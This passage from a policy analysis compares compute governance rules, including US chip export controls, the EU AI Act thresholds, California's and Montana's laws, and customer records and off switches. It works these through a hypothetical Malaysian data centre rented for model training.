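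Officials who can refuse chips could also grant them as favours to a friendly government or a company with good lobbyists. Under the November rule, the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five that need a licence after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). BIS can also require an individual company, by letter, to get a licence for a particular shipment. Holland & Knight note that some chip designers, including those headquartered in Israel, can't qualify for "authorized" status and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. These powers exist for security reasons, and their existence doesn't show that BIS has misused them.

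A government could use its control of compute to punish critics. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped providing services to the court. The dispute was about email, but Microsoft also rents out a large share of the world's AI chips.

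Companies can also act on their own judgement. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that compute providers did not seem to use their position for political or ideological purposes, but there are a few important exceptions. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, saying that Parler had failed to remove calls for violence. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Many people approved of both decisions, but in each case the company itself investigated the complaint, decided whether its customer was at fault and carried out the penalty.

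Established companies may also shape the rules to protect themselves. Sastry and colleagues warn of regulatory capture, in which a company uses the state's power for its own ends. Even a rule that at first covers only the largest companies can protect them later. If the rule requires customer checks above a fixed compute threshold, smaller companies will also have to run them as ordinary AI projects use more compute, and they have fewer customers to spread the cost over.

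### Five guardrails and the rules now in force

Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails against such abuses: excluding small-scale and non-AI computing from the rules, protecting privacy, restricting access in advance only to prevent very serious harm, reviewing the rules often, and giving people ways to challenge decisions. Current laws follow this advice unevenly.

Data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of advanced chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule can cover them and leave nearly all computing unaffected. The November rule's limit on renting to restricted companies is narrow enough to do this. At the $5.60 an hour that Sastry and colleagues assumed for an H100, renting 758 of them for a year would cost about $37 million, far more than an ordinary person could spend. The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is much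 broader. According to Holland & Knight, the new rule removed the Diffusion Rule's exception for low processing performance, so a Thai university that wants eight H100s for medical research appears to need a licence.

Compute rules can collect more private information than a regulator needs, which is often only a yes or no answer. Under the November rule, BIS needs to know whether a data centre supplies restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP. An independent auditor could answer that without giving the chip seller any details about the customers, but BIS has the seller ask for those details. The EU AI Act intrudes less on individuals at this stage, because a model's total training compute reveals almost nothing about any particular person.

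Export licences restrict access to compute before anyone has done harm. They are easiest to defend where smuggling is likely, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can't recover a chip once it has disappeared. They are harder to defend when they make a Brazilian hospital with no connection to China wait for permission.

Sastry and colleagues want regulators to check at least once a year whether thresholds are still suitable and whether controls are achieving their aims. Their model is the US list of dangerous pathogens, which officials must by law review every two years. California comes closest to this, with a yearly recommendation that the legislature can ignore. The EU sets no fixed date for revising its threshold. BIS has amended its chip rules almost every year since 2022, which keeps them current but doesn't show whether they work.

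The paper's procedural safeguards include public comment, whistleblower protection, internal inspectors, court review and public reports. The November rule took effect two months before its comment period closes, so companies must comply before BIS has read their objections. WilmerHale point out that the rule requires data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to restricted companies to get a licence within 90 days. It doesn't define "significant" for this purpose or specify which prohibition the licence would lift.

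It is also hard to tell who should answer for the rule, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) credits it to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Congress can question BIS officials in public, but the council's staff advise the president and rarely testify. A federal appeals court decided in 1996 that the council is not an agency under the Freedom of Information Act. A Malaysian company or an American senator may therefore struggle to find out why the limit is 12 million TPP.

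### Montana's right to compute

Some American legislators want to limit the government's power over computing directly. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) was the first law of this kind, and the governor signed it on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). State and local restrictions on owning or using computing for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest" if they infringe people's rights to property and free expression. This closely resembles strict scrutiny, the hardest test American courts apply to a law.

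Montana's act defines computing so broadly that it includes software, sensors, networks and analog tools. It gives the owner of 100,000 AI chips the same protection as the owner of a laptop. Sastry and colleagues would instead exempt small-scale computing from regulation and leave governments free to regulate the largest clusters.

The act lists some compelling interests, including stopping fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances from data centres. The list is not exhaustive, so a court could add preventing a catastrophe. The act also requires anyone who uses certain AI systems to control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy, but only after the system is in use. An earlier version also required a way to shut the system down. Legislators dropped that requirement, but *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026), a Mackinac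 Center article that favours such laws, says the act contains it.

If Montana adopted a safety law like California's, a duty to publish a safety framework might easily survive a court challenge, because it doesn't obviously restrict anyone's use of a computer. A state compute cap would be much harder to defend. Montana could argue that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. A developer could use Hooker's criticisms of thresholds to reply that the cap would stop harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones, so it isn't narrowly tailored. The developer could also argue that testing models would restrict people less.

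The act would not affect a federal cap or the export controls, because by its own terms it does not override federal law. It also restrains cities, counties and state agencies more firmly than it restrains the legislature, which can amend its own statutes. A group of New Hampshire legislators has proposed putting the right in the state constitution, according to the Mackinac Center. A constitutional right would be much harder to undo than a statute.

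Supporters sometimes claim more than Montana's act provides. ALEC is an organisation that drafts model laws for conservative state legislators. Its *Communications and Technology* says New Hampshire's similar bill would require the government to justify new burdens before they could take effect. Reason Foundation's *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the “Right to Compute”* (2026) says the bill would give innovators a way to seek redress. Montana's act does not set up an advance check or create a special claim for damages. Someone who objects to a restriction would normally have to go to court, which is easier for a large company than for a hobbyist.

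No other state appears to have passed such a law. New Hampshire's bill did not become law and went to further study (Citizens Count, *HB 1124 (2026)*, 2026). An Ohio House committee approved an amended bill on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, but the Ohio House's *House Bill 392* page shows no vote by the full House. South Carolina's bill went to committee. Gizmodo's *Right to compute laws are spreading across the US* reports that lawmakers in South Dakota were considering a bill and that Idaho's had failed in committee. It also says the timing of these proposals is convenient for corporations racing to build huge data centres.

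These laws limit governments' power over compute but not companies'. If Montana closed a start-up's servers, the start-up could use the act against the state, but the act would not help it if Amazon closed its account.

### Disclosure, secrecy and military exemptions

Other states have tried to make the owners of data centres more accountable. In September 2026, California's governor signed seven data-centre bills, according to CalMatters' *Newsom Clamps Down on California Data Centers* (2026). Three shift electricity costs from households to data centres, three require operators to disclose their use of water and other resources, and one removes exemptions from environmental review. The bills will help residents find out what local resources a data centre uses, but not who uses its chips or for what purpose.

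Florida's law of May 2026 is less consistent. It aims to make large data centres pay the full cost of their electricity and supports local governments' right to refuse them. But WUSF's *DeSantis signs bill adding regulations for 'hyper-scale' AI data centers* (2026) reports that the law also lets cities and counties sign agreements to keep a proposal secret for up to 12 months. Residents can't object to a project they don't know about, though companies may have good reasons to hide their plans from competitors.

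Safety sometimes requires secrecy. If officials published the details of a new way around a model's safeguards, more people could bypass them. But a government can also cite a real threat to avoid revealing that its case is weak. When an order gives no details, as with the Fable 5 directive, outsiders can't tell whether the government is withholding them for safety or to hide a weak case.

California's safety law offers a sensible compromise. Developers can redact parts of the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The public then knows that something is missing, and an investigator can ask for the full text later.

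Military exemptions are broader. Under Article 2(3), the EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems that governments or private companies supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because the purpose must be exclusive, the exclusion would not cover police use if a company sold an army's image-recognition system to the police for ordinary crime.

The exclusion mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models, while the act's exclusion for scientific research mentions both. A developer that sells a large model to the public therefore can't escape its duties by also selling it to an army. But a defence ministry that trained a model for its own use and never put it on the market would probably have no duties to the Commission, however much compute it used. The EU's energy reporting rules also exclude data centres that serve only defence or civil protection.

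National autonomy can conflict with accountability. A country may build its own cluster so that no foreign company can switch it off, then put the cluster under its defence ministry. Both foreign governments and the country's own AI regulator would then have less control over it. A treaty on compute caps would face the same problem, because states are least willing to admit inspectors to the sites that most worry their rivals.

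Sastry and colleagues suggest learning from nuclear inspectors, who have developed "information barriers" that confirm an agreed fact about a warhead without revealing its design. An AI equivalent would confirm that a military site had trained nothing above the cap, without revealing what it had trained. Until this works reliably, governments could use inspectors with security clearance or a parliamentary committee that meets in private. The public would have to trust their findings, but the ministry would no longer be checking its own compliance.

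### What a refused company can do

If BIS intends to refuse a licence to ship chips to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, its regulations require it to tell the applicant why, as far as national security and foreign policy allow. The applicant then has 20 days to reply. If BIS refuses the licence, the applicant has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS. The applicant is often the chip seller, so the data centre may have to rely on its supplier to argue its case, while the supplier is also trying to stay on good terms with BIS.

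The table compares this procedure with the EU AI Act's treatment of a company that provides a very large model.

| Question | US export licence | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company act before officials decide? | No | Usually |
| Must officials give reasons? | Yes, within security limits | Yes |
| Can the company reply first? | Yes, within 20 days | Yes, except in urgent cases |
| Who reconsiders the decision? | The head of BIS | The Commission, which can reassess a systemic-risk designation after six months |
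| Can a court review it? | Only on narrow grounds | Yes, and it can cancel or change a fine |
| What can legislators do? | Committees can demand licence records, and Congress can change the law | Parliament or the member states can block a change to the compute threshold |

The biggest difference is in what courts can review. American judges can normally strike down an agency's decision if it is arbitrary, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from that review. A company can still argue that BIS has violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave it. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for all of the November rule, so the second argument could succeed against parts of it. That argument wouldn't help a company complaining that BIS used a lawful power unfairly.

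This comparison is somewhat unfair to the United States, because the AI Act governs products in the EU's own market, while BIS decides whether strategic goods may leave the United States, and European governments also require licences for such exports. The Commission has been able to fine the providers of large models only since August 2026, so the courts have had little chance to show how closely they will examine its decisions. Even so, a developer can take a dispute with the Commission to independent judges, whereas an exporter refused a licence in the United States usually can't get such a judge to consider whether the refusal was reasonable.

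### Customers and foreign states

A customer that loses its cloud account usually has to rely on its contract, which the provider wrote. Parler sued Amazon, but in January 2021 a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service while the case continued. The EU's Digital Services Act gives customers a little more protection, because a hosting company that suspends a customer over illegal content or a breach of its terms must explain why. The explanation helps the customer decide whether to sue, but it doesn't restore the service.

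Sastry and colleagues argue that cloud companies should not decide who gets access under a safety rule, because they profit from every customer they accept. They want a regulator to decide and the provider to carry out the decision. This would also help customers, who could challenge an official order. If officials pressured a provider in private, the customer would see only a company ending a contract. Even a formal order may leave users with little to challenge if it is addressed to the developer, as the Fable 5 directive was.

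A foreign state has even fewer options. Malaysia, for example, can send comments to BIS like anyone else, negotiate, or threaten to buy Chinese chips. China complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the American chip controls in December 2022. The United States replied that the WTO was not the right place to discuss national security. The WTO's appeals body has also lacked enough judges to hear cases since 2019.

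That leaves Congress as the strongest check on BIS. Morrison Foerster notes predictions of "intense congressional oversight" of how the administration handles chip diversion, and the allegations about Megaspeed have increased the pressure. But members of Congress answer to American voters, and most of their recent criticism has been that too many chips reach China. Their oversight may make BIS explain itself more often, but it is more likely to push the bureau to refuse a Malaysian company than to treat it fairly.

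## What would the three purposes require of the same data centre?

To compare the three purposes, suppose a company headquartered in the United States owns a data centre in Malaysia with 20,000 H100s. It rents the whole site for 90 days to a Canadian developer, which trains a language model there and plans to sell it in Europe.

### How large is the run, and which rules apply?

If the chips reach 40% of their peak speed for 90 days, or about 7.78 million seconds, the run takes:

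20,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about six times the EU's threshold, which the run would pass after 15 days. It is below the threshold in California and the other American states, which the run would take about 146 days to reach. An error of 30% in either direction, the margin the European Commission allows, would not change either result. But California also counts later fine-tuning, so another 3.8 × 10^25 operations on the same model would bring the developer under its law.

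The developer booked the chips in advance, so it would know before training began that the model would exceed the EU's threshold. Its two weeks to notify the Commission could therefore start before training does.

The November 2026 US rule measures the chips' power instead of the size of the run. The site has about 316 million TPP, some 26 times the rule's limit of 12 million. However, the limit counts only computing power that companies from China and other restricted countries can use, and they can use none of this site's. Because the owner is American, its chips don't need the special licence for Malaysia, provided the supplier reports each shipment. National Law Review's list of what these monthly reports must contain includes the parties' ultimate parent companies, the product, the quantity and the destination, but not the customers who will rent the chips.

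The owner also has to consider its customer's customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the rule also applies when a customer uses rented chips to supply models to restricted companies. If the Canadian developer trained its model for a Chinese carmaker's German subsidiary, the site could therefore need a licence even though no Chinese company had rented a chip. It is less clear how much of the computing would count if the subsidiary were one of thousands of customers for the finished model.

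### The four choices for each purpose

The table applies the four choices behind every compute rule to this site.

| Choice | Safety | Accountability | National autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured? | Operations in the run, then the model's dangerous abilities | Who rented the chips, when, and on whose behalf | Who controls the site, and how quickly users could replace it |
| Who bears the duty? | The developer, with the owner confirming its chip use | The owner keeps records, and the developer explains its conduct | The owner, and the government that wants a fallback |
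| Who receives the information? | A safety regulator, here the European Commission | An investigator or court that can demand an explanation | The government whose autonomy is at stake |
| What follows a breach? | Extra safeguards, a fine or withdrawal of the model | A penalty that someone other than the owner or developer decides | A penalty for the owner, and a move to other computing |

Safety mainly requires knowing what the developer is training. The data centre's owner can confirm that 20,000 chips ran for 90 days, but only tests can show whether the model would help someone build a weapon. The Commission can demand those tests because the developer wants to sell in Europe. If the developer dropped that plan, neither the EU's threshold nor the American states' would apply to the same run.

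Accountability depends on knowing who ordered the run and who keeps the records. The owner has the contract and the bills, and the chip supplier should have information about the owner's customer checks. Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* (2026) advises exporters to keep their records for at least five years.

Malaysia's government knows much less. Its rules don't require data centres to name their end users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. On 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, also in The Straits Times, reports that he had asked the United States for a list of chip buyers. If someone used the site to attack a Malaysian hospital, Malaysian investigators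 might need to ask the American owner or the US government who the customer was.

The autonomy question is who could switch the site off. The owner could use its own control software to lock the developer out, and the US government could order it to do so. Malaysia could send in the police or cut the power. It could also stop the owner from taking the chips abroad, because the Malaysian trade ministry's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (MITI, 2025) requires a permit for such exports.

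Malaysia has legal power over the building but may still find it hard to defy Washington. Data-centre and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. Asked about the American rules, its second finance minister said "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

The answer also depends on whose autonomy is at stake. Canada and the developer's European customers have no direct authority over the site. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch", according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A shutdown during training would delay the Canadian model, but the developer could resume from the last saved copy. European customers would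 have more to fear from a shutdown once they relied on the finished model.

### If the developer's parent is Chinese

Changing the developer's parent company does not affect its European duties, but the rental then requires an American licence, even though the data centre's owner is American. Without a licence, the owner could rent the developer at most 757 of the site's 20,000 chips, and the same run would take about six and a half years.

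This version of the case is close to common practice. The Straits Times reports an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia limits its cloud partners to doing 49% of their business with Chinese customers. On this site, 49% would be 9,800 chips, about 13 times the American limit, so an owner could comply with Nvidia's rule and still need a licence.

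A 90-day run that began on 18 November would end the day before 17 February, the deadline by which operators that already serve restricted companies must get a licence. The run might still be illegal, because BIS's disputed reading of its 2023 controls already covers a site that a Chinese company mostly uses, and this developer would use the whole site.

For a new rental, the owner would have to apply without knowing what BIS will weigh, because the rule gives no factors for the case-by-case review, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The article also says the Commerce Department may not enforce the rule, since President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang while the chip-diversion scandal was unresolved. If the department does enforce it, the effect could be large. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*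 (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said that losing all its overseas computing could lengthen the gap between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year.

The developer might also have duties to Beijing. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 40 more technologies, many of them in AI, and immediately required companies to register exports of these technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says the requirement covers licensing the technology abroad, but that it is less clear what counts as exporting an AI model. A Chinese developer selling in Europe could therefore need American permission to train its model and have to register with China before licensing it.

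### If the owner is Malaysian

A Malaysian owner's suppliers would need an American licence for new chips, whoever rented them. Chips installed before the rule took effect could keep serving the Canadian developer. According to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, Johari expects lighter checks when a data centre's final customers are American. A Canadian customer might therefore mean more questions and a longer wait.

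Malaysia would gain some control over the site, because the company's managers and headquarters would be under Malaysian law. The US government could no longer direct the owner as an American company, but its export rules would still apply to the chips and it could refuse to license replacements. The change would also make the site harder to equip, and analysts in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect the industry to shift towards American companies for this reason.

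### If the chips are Chinese

Suppose that the American owner had instead installed enough Huawei chips to do the same work. The EU would still count 6.2 × 10^25 operations, since the make of chip doesn't affect its threshold. But the owner would risk breaching American export rules. In May 2025 BIS said it presumes that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips were made in breach of those rules, so that using them without authorisation is a further breach.

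Lawyers differ on how strong this guidance is. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) says it effectively prohibits anyone, American or not, from using the chips. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) says that using them "risks violating" the rules and that buyers should ask the supplier for proof of authorisation. Either way, few American companies would take the risk. Johari told data-centre operators that "other chips are fine", which may be true of the November rule but is too reassuring about Huawei's chips.

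Malaysia would also know less about the site. Its planned disclosure rules will cover only chips under American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). That suits a government that mainly wants to satisfy the United States, but one that wanted to track the computing on its territory, for safety or its own planning, would count every advanced chip.

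Huawei's chips might not finish the run on time. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers.

### If the work is inference only

The Canadian developer might instead use the site to run a finished model. Each token then takes about two operations per parameter instead of six. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the same computing would produce:

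(6.2 × 10^25) ÷ (2 × 405 × 10^9) ≈ 76 trillion tokens

That is nearly five times as much text as Meta used to train the model. The real figure would be lower, because chips usually reach a smaller share of their peak speed when they generate text. None of this computing would count towards the EU's threshold if it were used only to answer customers' questions. But if the developer used the answers to train another model, the Commission would count the computing that produced them. The owner would have trouble telling these two uses apart.

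Inference also makes it harder to find out who is responsible for harm. The owner sees one customer, the developer, which may serve millions of people, so an investigator would also need the developer's records. Some owners know even less. The Straits Times quotes Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, as saying that companies that provide only the physical infrastructure may have limited knowledge of who ultimately uses the computing. A shutdown would also do more immediate damage, since European customers would lose the service unless the developer had spare chips elsewhere.

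The table compares the five versions of the case.

| Case | EU AI Act | US export controls | Records | Who could stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | Developer must notify the Commission and test the model | No licence, but the supplier reports shipments | Owner and chip supplier hold most of them | Owner, Malaysia, and the US through the owner |
| Chinese parent | Same | Licence needed because of the customer | Developer may also have to register exports with China | Same, but the US has a specific rule to enforce |
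| Malaysian owner | Same | Licence needed for new chips | The main records are with a Malaysian company | Owner and Malaysia, while the US can block new chips |
| Chinese chips | Same | Owner risks a breach by using them | Malaysia's planned disclosures would omit the chips | Same as the original case |
| Inference only | No new duty, unless the outputs train a model | Same as the original case | Developer's records of its users become essential | Same, but users lose the service at once |

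### Customer records and off switches

Customer records can serve several purposes at once. An investigator could use them to find the developer, and a safety regulator could compare them with the developer's account of its training. They would help Malaysia's autonomy only if its government had its own copy. Currently, the data centre gives the information to the chip supplier, and BIS can demand it from the supplier.

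Malaysia could instead require owners to file these records with a Malaysian regulator, which would tell BIS only whether restricted companies were above the limit. Tan recommends a confidential reporting system to protect commercial secrets. BIS might object that Malaysia has a financial reason to be lenient, so it would probably want an independent auditor to check the regulator's answers.

Contracts can also serve more than one purpose. Katten advises owners to make customers state what they will use the chips for, including model training, and to reserve the right to audit, suspend or terminate the service. These statements would help a safety regulator. The right to suspend is more contentious. The owner could use it to stop a dangerous training run within minutes, but the US government could also make the owner use it in a trade dispute with Canada.

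An off switch built into the chips would sharpen this conflict, especially if the owner were Malaysian. The US government would have no American owner to give orders to, but it could still stop the chips if it held the key to the switch. That might be valuable if the developer lost control of a dangerous model, but it would also take away much of the autonomy Malaysia had gained from local ownership.

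The developer could protect itself against a shutdown by regularly saving a copy of its unfinished model in Canada. It could then resume training on other chips if Washington cut off the site for political reasons, but also if a regulator stopped the run because the model was dangerous. The Commission could still keep the finished model off the European market, because its authority depends on where the developer sells the model, not where it was trained.
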